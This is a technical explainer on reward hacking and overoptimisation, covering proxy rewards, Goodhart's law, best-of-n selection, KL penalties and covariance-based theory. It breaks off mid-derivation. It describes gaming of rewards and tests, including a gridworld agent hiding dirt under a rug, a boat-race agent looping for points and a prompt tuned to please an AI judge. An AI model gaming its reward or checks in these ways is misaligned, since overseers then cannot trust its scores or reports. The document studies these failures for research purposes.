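# Overoptimisation against a gameable reward: how search pressure shrinks the reward difference between honest and hacked outputs

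## Proxy rewards, hacked outputs and the two gaps

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises an AI system's score without doing the task the score stands for. It can arise wherever designers cannot measure their goal directly and optimise a substitute, such as a rating from a learned model, the share of tests a program passes, or a sensor reading. The work usually improves along with the score under light optimisation pressure, but under heavy pressure the score often keeps climbing after the work has stopped improving or started to get worse. This later stage is called overoptimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model does get better at what is measured, but the measure only approximates the goal.

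*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents an example small enough to check by hand. A simulated cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one of them a disposal bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can drop a rug over the dirt. The reward is the number of cells that don't look dirty to a cheap sensor, but the designer wants the dirt in the bin.

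Before training anything, Osei wrote two policies (rules for choosing actions) by hand and ran each for 40 steps on 20 random layouts. The exploiter, which covers any dirt it stands on, averaged 24.0 on the sensor, the maximum possible, and delivered nothing. The honest policy averaged 23.9 on the sensor and delivered 3.6 of the four units. Hiding dirt therefore earned an average of 0.1 points more reward than cleaning it.

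Osei then trained a small neural network on the sensor reward for 500 episodes, with an extra term that guided it towards the dirt and the bin without changing which behaviour was optimal. Deliveries stayed near zero throughout training. The finished agent scored 23, used the rug twice and delivered nothing. A second agent was trained with a penalty of two points each time it covered dirt and another two if the episode ended with dirt still on board. It also scored 23, but it covered no dirt and made two deliveries.

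The sensor gives one point when dirt disappears from a cell, whether under a rug or into the vacuum, and nothing more for the trip to the bin. The penalty should help because a covered cell then nets minus one point, while a delivered unit still nets plus one. It is harder to say how much the penalty achieved by itself, because the second agent also had 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from 20 recorded runs of honest cleaning. Those demonstrations probably account for much of the improvement. In an earlier version of the method, ordinary experience gradually overwrote them, and performance slid back towards that of the unpenalised agent. Osei also describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt, but the paper's own accounts record one unit of cost and no covering, which means the agent picked up one unit and never delivered it. Both trained agents learned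 only a single fixed layout.

### The score–quality gap and the honest–hacked margin

The sensor count in this example is the proxy reward, the score that training optimises. True quality is how well the behaviour does what the designer wanted, which here is the number of units in the bin. Outside toy worlds nobody can measure true quality directly, so experimenters estimate it with an independent check such as separately written tests or expert review. An output can be an answer, a program or an episode of robot behaviour. An honest output earns its proxy reward by attempting the task as intended, while a hacked output earns it by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

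Two differences matter, and they are easy to confuse. Write $\hat R$ for the proxy reward and $R$ for true quality. The score–quality gap of a model $\pi$ is

$$g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R],$$

the average proxy reward of its outputs minus their average true quality. A positive gap means that the score flatters the work. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this sign. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, subtracts the other way round, so readers who move between the two need to flip it.

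The honest–hacked margin compares two outputs on the proxy alone:

$$m = \hat R(y_{\text{honest}}) - \hat R(y_{\text{hacked}}).$$

The reward gap is positive when the honest output earns more reward than the hacked one. For the two hand-written cleaning policies it is 23.9 − 24.0 = −0.1, but it can be far more negative. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

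The gap means nothing unless both scores share a scale. Subtract the raw cleaning numbers and the exploiter has a gap of 24.0, while the honest policy has a gap of 20.3, which makes honest cleaning look almost as bad as hiding dirt. Nearly all of that is an artefact. The grid has 24 cells besides the bin, and 20 of them were clean from the start. Take those 20 points off and the proxy counts units of dirt, just as true quality does. The exploiter's gap is then 4.0 and the honest policy's is 0.3. On this scale Osei proves an exact identity: in any episode, the rise in proxy reward equals deliveries plus units covered or abandoned, so the penalty falls on precisely the gap. (The figures for the first trained agent don't quite add up. A rise from 20 to 23 is three points, and Osei reports two.)

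Few real proxies have such a convenient unit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had to construct one for the learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by shifting every model's scores so that the untrained policy averaged zero, then rescaling them. Wahi suggests reporting how far the gap has moved from its starting value, which removes any constant offset. The margin is less sensitive to units because both of its terms are proxy scores, so changing the units changes its size but not its sign.

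The gap usually widens under optimisation pressure, which is how hard the search pursues the proxy, whether in samples drawn, training steps or distance from the starting model. An output can reach the top of the ranking by being good or by benefiting from a scoring error. Real improvement gets harder as the work gets better, and in the gridworld it stops at four units of dirt, so any further gains have to come from errors. If a robot acts as the exploiter in a fraction $h$ of its episodes and as the honest policy otherwise, its gap is $0.3 + 3.7h$, which rises from 0.3 to 4.0 as $h$ goes from 0 to 1.

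The margin in that calculation stays at −0.1 throughout. With a fixed scorer, the margin between two particular outputs cannot change, but search pressure changes which outputs are compared. An early attempt to fool a test suite might pass one test in ten while an honest program passes six, but after more search the trick might pass all ten. The honest program may improve as well, but it has the same maximum score. When nearly all outputs score close to that maximum, the proxy has saturated and the margin is close to zero. If exploiting the flaw earns more proxy reward than the task ever could, as in the boat race, the margin falls below zero. The shrinkage matters because training responds to differences in proxy reward, and this is the difference that favours the real goal.

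None of this is guaranteed. If a proxy overrates every output by the same constant, the gap is positive but never widens, and optimising the proxy does no harm because it still ranks outputs perfectly.

### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

Economists met the problem earlier. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone leans on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms behind it:

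- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also chooses the most flattering noise.
- Extremal: selection moves into extreme cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone intervenes on the metric or its causes and breaks the link that made it informative, like a teacher who alters the grades.
- Adversarial: another agent with its own goals exploits the metric, as in the story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

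The rug in the gridworld looks most like the causal kind, since it changes the reading without removing the dirt. For learned reward models, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual decline in true quality to the extremal kind. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, it scores length highly even past the point where more length helps. Gao and colleagues set aside the adversarial kind because they thought their models, which were of the GPT-3 generation, were too weak for it.

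Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the intuition into a definition. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the average returns of a policy under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot with three equally important rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never ranks one clean room above two.

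Safe cases like this depend on limiting the choice of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the robot may also randomise in any way, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Practically every proxy in use is therefore hackable. This means that a bad trade exists somewhere, but not necessarily that training will find it. The definition also uses strict inequalities, so a hack that exactly ties with honest work does not count as a disagreement, even though the score then does nothing to steer training towards the honest version. The margin does cover such ties, and the cleaning robot is 0.1 points away from one.

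### How training and selection push on a proxy

Language-model developers mostly use three kinds of proxy. A reward model is a network that learns from pairs of answers in which a person picked the better one, then gives any new answer a single score. An AI judge is a language model that scores an answer, often against a written rubric. An automatic checker runs unit tests on a program or compares a final answer with the known solution. Checkers usually ignore how the answer was produced, despite their reputation for being hard to fool. Wang and colleagues describe all three proxies as lossy compression because many different behaviours map to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score the same.

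The simplest way to optimise against any of these proxy rewards is best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ outputs from a model, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The model itself doesn't change.

Policy-gradient training changes the model. It samples outputs, scores them, and works out an advantage for each, meaning how much better it did than some baseline. It then adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. PPO, a widely used method of this type, trains a second network to supply the baseline. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) does without one. It samples a group of outputs to the same prompt and uses the group as its own yardstick:

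$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Four outputs with scores 1, 1, 0, 0 get advantages +1, +1, −1, −1. Advantages depend only on score differences within the group, so a group whose outputs all earn the same score provides no learning signal.

KL divergence measures how far all this has moved a model from where it started. For a new output distribution $P$ and a starting distribution $Q$ it is

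$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as $P$ puts weight on outputs that $Q$ considered unlikely. Many training runs subtract a multiple of it from the reward, to hold the model near its starting point. For best-of-n it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$: about 1.2 for eight draws and 5.9 for a thousand. KL is a convenient gauge of pressure within one method. Across methods it misleads, because reinforcement learning spends far more of it than best-of-n does for a similar gain in score.

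### What true quality does as the proxy rises

A toy model from Wahi shows two of the three troublesome curves. A generator has five possible outputs, which it produces with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005. Their true qualities are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Proxy A scores them 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00, so its serious mistakes concern the two rarest outputs. Proxy B scores them 0.90, 0.50, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.10, and its big mistake is the commonest output of all, which is worthless. Best-of-n can be worked out exactly here. If a single draw scores no higher than output $i$ with probability $F_i$, then the best of $n$ draws does so with probability $F_i^n$. That gives these averages:

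| Draws (n) | Proxy A reward | True quality under A | Proxy B reward | True quality under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under proxy A, true quality rises and then falls. Light selection weeds out the worthless common output and mostly keeps the good one. Heavy selection finds the rare outputs that the proxy overrates, and by a thousand draws it returns almost nothing else. Overoptimisation begins at about eight draws. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with real reward models. Under proxy B, with the same generator and true goal, quality falls from the second draw because the hack is already the most likely output and selection favours it.

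*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) shows that, under certain conditions, true quality in best-of-n changes direction at most once as n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. Knowing that the proxy is imperfect is not enough to predict which of these will happen.

In the remaining problem case, the proxy rises while actual performance stays flat. Osei's first agent is one example, since its deliveries stayed near zero for 500 episodes. Wahi reports another from a production system, where the team revised a prompt by copying vocabulary the AI judge rewarded. The judge's pass rate for the model's stated reasons rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model's precision at finding actual defects did not change.

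Whether the true reward looks flat can depend on how it is measured, though. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train a language model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while their true reward stayed near zero. It gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, so random guessing and never answering both average zero. But accuracy on held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072, mostly because the trained model had stopped giving answers in the required form.

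## What theory says stronger selection does to true quality

More optimisation pressure can raise true quality, leave it flat or lower it, depending on how the proxy reward and true quality vary together among the outputs a model currently produces. A little more pressure raises true quality if the higher-scoring outputs tend to be better, and lowers it if they tend to be worse. This relationship is exact in a simple model of optimisation.

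### The covariance identity

Take one prompt and a starting model $\pi_0$ that gives each possible output $y$ some probability. To tilt the model towards the proxy with strength $\lambda$, multiply each probability by $e^{\lambda \hat R(y)}$ and rescale so that they sum to one:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda \hat R(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda \hat R(y)}.$$

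At $\lambda = 0$ this is the starting model, and as $\lambda$ grows, probability concentrates on the top-scoring outputs. The formula is the exact solution to a common training objective, the average proxy reward minus a KL penalty of weight $1/\lambda$, so a large $\lambda$ means a weak penalty. Actual training only approximates this solution.

To see what a small increase in $\lambda$ does, differentiate. The derivative of $\log Z(\lambda)$ is the current average score, which gives

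$$\frac{d\pi_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda} = \pi_\lambda(y)\left(\hat R(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat R]\right).$$

An output gains probability if it scores above the current average and loses probability if it scores below. Multiply both sides by true quality $R(y)$ and add up over all outputs:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat R R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat R]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[R] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat R, R).$$

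As selection gets stronger, true quality changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward. It rises when the covariance is positive, stays the same when it is zero, and falls when it is negative.

Putting $\hat R$ in place of $R$ turns the covariance into a variance, which is never negative, so the average proxy reward keeps rising as long as the scores differ, whatever happens to true quality. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the same identity to a tilted distribution of inputs and states that the proxy improves while the true value stalls or falls wherever the covariance is zero or negative. Subtracting the two slopes gives the rate at which the gap between score and quality changes, $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat R, \hat R - R)$. The gap therefore widens when higher-scoring outputs are also more overrated.

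The covariance is taken over the current model's outputs, so checking a reward model on ordinary outputs before training estimates the slope at $\lambda = 0$ and gives little information about the slope later on. The slope may be close to zero because the remaining differences in score are unrelated to quality, or because improvements from honest outputs cancel the damage from hacked ones. Saturation also flattens the slope, because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and a saturated score has a standard deviation close to zero.

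### Rare flaws and common flaws

Wahi's generator has five outputs, labelled here a to e from lowest to highest score under proxy A. Best-of-n returns c when at least one draw is c and no draw scores higher. Outputs a, b and c together make up 0.96 of the generator's draws, and a and b alone make up 0.80, so with eight draws the probability of returning c is $0.96^8 - 0.80^8 = 0.721 - 0.168$, or about 0.554. The same calculation gives the other entries in the table.

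| Output | True quality | Proxy A | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.300 | 0.164 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| c | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.554 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| d | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.035 | 0.239 | 0.652 | 0.277 |
| e | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.274 | 0.723 |
| **Average true quality** | | | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
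| **Average proxy reward** | | | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At eight draws the average quality is $0.5(0.164) + 0.9(0.554) + 0.4(0.239) + 0.1(0.039) = 0.68$. By 256 draws only d and e are left, and the average is $0.4(0.277) + 0.1(0.723) = 0.18$. The proxy has meanwhile risen from 0.30 to 0.98.

Tilting produces the same shape. The covariance is +0.103 under the starting distribution, so quality rises at first. Quality peaks at about 0.67 near $\lambda = 6$, where the covariance crosses zero, and falls to 0.40 by $\lambda = 20$. The two overrated outputs account for only 4 per cent of draws at first, so the score–quality gap hardly moves and the early data would not look alarming.

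Proxy B ranks outputs b to e in the right order and scores them almost exactly right. Its one serious mistake is to score the worthless output a at 0.90. That mistake alone makes the covariance −0.028 before any optimisation, so quality falls from the start. Best-of-n returns a whenever at least one draw is a, which happens 75 per cent of the time with two draws and 99.6 per cent of the time with eight.

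Wahi also tried a weaker optimiser, meant to resemble prompt editing, that can only shift probability in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Against proxy A, it ended at a quality of 0.60 and a proxy reward of 0.79 because it couldn't concentrate probability on e. Against proxy B, quality ended at 0.04. Restricting the search offers some protection against a flaw that affects rare outputs, but very little against one that affects something the model already does half the time.

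### When quality can turn only once

The theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that true quality turns at most once needs a more precise statement. Replace each score by its percentile $u$ among the starting model's outputs, so that $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and let $r(u)$ be the true quality at that percentile. The best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, which gives an average quality of

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

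Their theorem assumes that no two outputs tie, that true quality is bounded, and that more pressure always shifts weight up the ranking in a regular way, as best-of-n does. Looking at how quality changes along the proxy's ranking, near the bottom and near the top, then tells the four possible shapes apart:

| Shape of the curve | Quality near the bottom of the ranking | Quality near the top |
|---|---|---|
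| Steady improvement | rises with score | rises with score |
| Hacking (up, then down) | rises with score | falls with score |
| "Grokking" (down, then up) | falls with score | rises with score |
| Immediate decline | falls with score | falls with score |

The theorem as stated is too strong, though. A counterexample that satisfies all its stated assumptions has five outputs, listed from lowest to highest proxy score, with starting probabilities of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.0001 and true qualities of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Average quality is 0.09 for one draw, 0.73 for 25, 0.28 for 250, 0.70 for 2,500 and 0.08 for 25,000, so it has three turning points.

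The result does hold if $r(u)$ changes direction at most once. If quality rises along the ranking up to some percentile and then falls, extra draws keep moving weight from the rising stretch to the falling one, so once expected quality starts to fall, it keeps falling. Proxy A meets this condition, with qualities of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 in score order. Whether a real reward model meets it has to be tested, and one with several flaws at different depths of its ranking might not.

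The labels can also mislead, because they describe the curve over the whole mathematical range of $n$, starting near zero. Proxy B is labelled "hacking" in this table because quality rises along its ranking until the last output, but its turning point is at $n \approx 0.5$. Anyone using it would start at $n = 1$ and see only decline.

If there is just one peak, it is easy to search for. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the setting where the slope of true quality is zero. It also works for soft best-of-n, which draws $n$ outputs and picks one at random with weights proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$. By the same covariance identity as before, the covariance between percentile and true quality is zero at the best $\lambda$. In one test, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the true reward run opposite to the proxy among the top-scoring responses. With only the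 top 5 per cent reversed, a well-chosen $\lambda$ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10 per cent from around 50 draws onward. HedgeTune requires trusted quality scores for a sample of outputs, which are usually scarce.

Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, get a rule of thumb for how hard to push. They add random noise to the scores before picking the winner, mainly to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model, and with many draws this reproduces the tilted model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical size of the reward model's error on the starting model's outputs. Let $C$ measure how rarely the starting model produces the outputs a good policy would favour ($C = 1$ means it already behaves like that policy). If the errors follow a normal distribution, the loss relative to the good policy is at most roughly

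$$\frac{C}{\lambda} + \lambda\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\sqrt{C}.$$

The $C/\lambda$ term is the loss from selecting too weakly on the proxy, and the $\lambda\varepsilon^2$ term is the loss from overoptimisation. They balance at $\lambda = \sqrt{C}/\varepsilon$, so a reward model with twice the error should be used with half the selection pressure. Softening the selection can't remove the loss entirely. Jain and colleagues restate a lower bound by Huang and colleagues under which every selection method loses at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ for some combination of reward model and true goal.

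### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is meant to limit the damage a model can do by keeping it close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as true quality plus an error, and shows that whether the penalty works depends on the tails of the error distribution. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$, so that enormous errors are rare but not astronomically rare.

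Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A model can add at least ten points to its average proxy reward by producing outputs with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred, at a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.15. It can also do so by producing outputs with errors above 100,000 one time in ten thousand, at a divergence of about 0.002. Even larger and rarer errors can bring the divergence as close to zero as desired while keeping the gain. With a light tail of $e^{-t}$ instead, the same two changes require divergences of about 9.9 and 10.0, so making the errors larger and rarer doesn't reduce the divergence.

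In the heavy-tailed case, the model behaves as before nearly all the time, so its true quality stays near the starting average while its proxy reward can be as high as you like. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them, and they think it more likely in practice that reward and divergence would grow together. They get a similar result when they replace the KL penalty with a cutoff that keeps only outputs above some score. If the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, the average quality of the remaining outputs returns to the starting average as the cutoff rises.

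The good news is that light-tailed errors, if they are also independent of quality, let true quality grow without limit as the penalty weakens (assuming quality has no maximum). Independence is doing a lot of work here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy's error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. This proxy is correct on average at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. But the very highest scores come almost entirely from outputs in that middle band with lucky errors. As selection gets harder, average quality therefore settles at 1, the top of the band, instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but outputs near the top of the band need the least luck to reach a very high score.)

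To see which case applies to real systems, they tested two open reward models, built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Scores on sampled text looked roughly normal, with one ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched adversarially for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one in 1 per cent of its outputs would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Best-of-n would need at least 1.7 million draws to reach that divergence. So these reward models don't appear to have catastrophically heavy tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

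This does not explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors depend on quality, meaning that whatever earns an output an undeserved score also tends to make it worse.

Scores with a fixed maximum, such as test pass rates, can't have heavy tails, so capping the reward removes the catastrophic case. It doesn't remove ordinary overoptimisation, since Wahi's proxy A never exceeds 1 and still fails. Capping is also a mistake if the real goal has heavy tails. For example, a trading agent whose profits and losses are clipped can get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

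### What distance from the starting model guarantees

A bounded error does make the KL divergence useful. If the error $\hat R - R$ always lies in an interval of width $M$, the score–quality gap satisfies

$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)}{2}}.$$

The gap is the average error, which can change by at most $M$ times the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of outputs. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds that distance by the square root.

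For best-of-n, the formula for the divergence follows from the percentile density $n u^{n-1}$. The logarithm of this density is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$, and $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ under the density, so the average of the whole expression is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound in general. The true divergence can be well below it when there are few possible outputs. For example, the formula keeps growing with $n$, but the divergence of best-of-n under proxy A can never exceed $\log(1/0.005) = 5.3$, because output e already has a probability of 0.005.

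Together, the two bounds limit how much the gap can change at a given number of draws. Proxy A's errors range from −0.1 to 0.9, so $M = 1$. At two draws the limit is 0.31, and the actual change is about 0.005. At eight draws the limit is 0.78, and the actual change is about 0.1. From twenty draws on, the limit exceeds 1, which is already the most the gap could change. The combined bound is therefore loose while quality is still improving, and it stops being informative soon after quality peaks.

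Distance from the starting model can't be used to rank methods by how exploitable they are. Wahi shows this with three outputs that the starting model produces equally often. All three are worthless, but the proxy gives the second one a score of 1 and the others 0, so the gap between average proxy score and true quality starts at 1/3. One method can move the probabilities to (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), a divergence of 0.280, which reduces the gap to 0.15 because the overscored output becomes less likely. Another can move them to (0.333, 0.4, 0.267), a divergence of only 0.013, which raises the gap to 0.4.

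A safe ranking needs the stronger condition that one method can produce every policy the other can. Its worst possible gap is then at least as large as the other's. This still compares only what the methods could do, since a search over a larger set of policies may never find the bad ones.

### The geometry of reinforcement learning

Tilting and best-of-n treat each output as a single choice. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes many choices in a row, and the environment limits which combinations are possible. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to explain overoptimisation in this setting.

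They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list of frequencies is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points that some policy can reach form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's average return is the dot product of its point with that direction. The angle between two reward functions, ignoring any components that no policy can affect, measures how much they disagree. An angle of zero means they rank all policies identically.

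Inside the shape, moving straight along the proxy direction also raises the true return, as long as the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is below 90 degrees. When the optimiser reaches a wall, it can no longer move straight ahead, so it slides along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true return.

In a two-dimensional example, optimising the proxy first raises the true return and then lowers it. The proxy direction is (0.6, 0.8), the true direction is (−0.6, 0.8), about 74 degrees away, and a wall blocks movement above height 1. From the origin, each unit of movement in the proxy direction adds 1 to the proxy and 0.28 to the true return. After 1.25 units the path reaches the wall, with the proxy at 1.25 and the true return at 0.35. Moving one unit right along the wall then raises the proxy to 1.85 but lowers the true return to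 −0.25.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. If you are confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, you stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy vector. Below that rate, some reward function within the angle $\theta$ would be getting worse. In the example, $\sin\theta$ is 0.96. The proxy gains 1 per unit before the wall and 0.6 along it, so the rule stops at the wall, where the true reward peaks.

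The rule is pessimistic, so it can stop the agent too early. If the true direction had been (0.8, 0.6), the agent would have gained another 0.8 by sliding along the wall, on top of the 1.2 it already had. Someone who knew only that the angle was at most 74 degrees would still have stopped.

In experiments on small simulated environments, true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. It lost less when the angle was small, that is, when the proxy was already good. If the true angle is larger than the assumed one, the protection can fail completely. Estimating the frequencies also takes a lot of resources and gives noisy results in large environments, so the rule is more useful as an explanation than as a tool for training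 language models.

### Predicting the damage, and averaging it away

The covariance identity gives a slope. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the total change in quality between the starting model and the tilted one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[R] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(R,\; \frac{e^{\lambda\hat R}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\lambda\hat R}]}\right).$$

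The right-hand side depends only on the starting model, so a developer could in principle sample from that model, score the samples with both the proxy and a trusted measure, and predict the effect of optimisation before training anything. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest choosing between reward models this way. In their tests, the estimate of the gain in the optimised reward usually settled within a thousand samples per prompt, but it settled more slowly under strong pressure.

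That slowness matters a great deal for overoptimisation. Output e in Wahi's example has a starting probability of 0.005, so a hundred samples would miss it 61 per cent of the time, and the forecast would then leave out the output that later takes over.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare a model tilted towards the proxy with one tilted equally hard towards true quality. Tilting towards the proxy multiplies each output's weight by an extra factor of $e^{\lambda(\hat R - R)}$ before rescaling. Output e is overrated by 0.9, so its extra factor is about 220 at $\lambda = 6$ and about 66 million at $\lambda = 20$. They describe the resulting loss of quality as growing exponentially with the error and with $\lambda$. The extra factor does grow this way, but the loss levels off when quality is bounded. Under proxy A, the loss in the limit of large $\lambda$ is at most 0.8, the difference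 in true quality between output c and output e.

In their experiments on summarisation and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO (a method that trains directly on preference pairs) fell well short. This supports using the tilted model as a stand-in for best-of-n. It doesn't show that best-of-n produces better work, because the comparison uses the same reward for optimising and scoring, and a method that raises the reward efficiently is also efficient at finding the reward's errors.

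The same mathematics supports using an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models. If the models' errors are independent and average out to zero for every output, the true quality reached by optimising the average score falls short of what optimising true quality directly would give, but the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ as the number of models $k$ grows. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the models share, such as overrating long answers, and shared errors are likely when developers fine-tune all the models from one base model.

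The guarantee is also weak because the shortfall carries a constant that depends on pressure. For rewards between −1 and 1, this constant is $\lambda e^{2\lambda}$ in the worst case, which is nearly a million at $\lambda = 6$. Actual ensembles may do far better, but the theorem by itself guarantees little under strong pressure, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments.

### Must every imperfect proxy fail?

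Skalse and colleagues' result that practically every proxy is hackable does not imply that enough selection pressure always lowers true quality. A proxy with a constant error, $\hat R = R + c$, is a counterexample. In the tilted model, the factor $e^{\lambda c}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The covariance between proxy and true quality is the variance of true quality, so true quality never falls as $\lambda$ increases. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because the method only compares outputs to the same prompt.

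Best-of-n uses only the proxy's ranking of outputs, so errors that preserve the ranking don't affect it. A proxy equal to the cube of true quality would give most outputs the wrong score but still select the same outputs as true quality would. Training is more sensitive to the size of the score differences. A proxy equal to one hundredth of true quality ranks outputs correctly, but makes the initial rate of improvement a hundred times smaller. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that errors that preserve the ranking can slow policy-gradient training in this way, while some errors that change the ranking are harmless or even helpful.

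Skalse and colleagues' impossibility result no longer applies when the choice of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, with a correction, their companion theorem for finite sets. Unless the policies' behaviours all lie along a single line, every true reward has at least one useful proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but never reverses a preference. For a developer choosing among ten saved versions of a model, the theorem guarantees that a safe imperfect proxy exists, but it doesn't provide a way to recognise one without already knowing the true reward.

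## How the honest–hacked margin sets the training signal

Whether more selection helps depends on the covariance between proxy reward and true quality. Sorting outputs into honest and hacked splits that covariance into three parts, only one of which includes the honest–hacked margin.

### Splitting the covariance

Let $p$ be the share of hacks among the current model's outputs. Let $m$ be the average proxy reward of its honest outputs minus that of its hacked ones, and let $d$ be the same difference in true quality. The law of total covariance, a standard identity, gives

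$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat R, R) = (1-p)\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{honest}}(\hat R, R) + p\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{hacked}}(\hat R, R) + p(1-p)\,m\,d.$$

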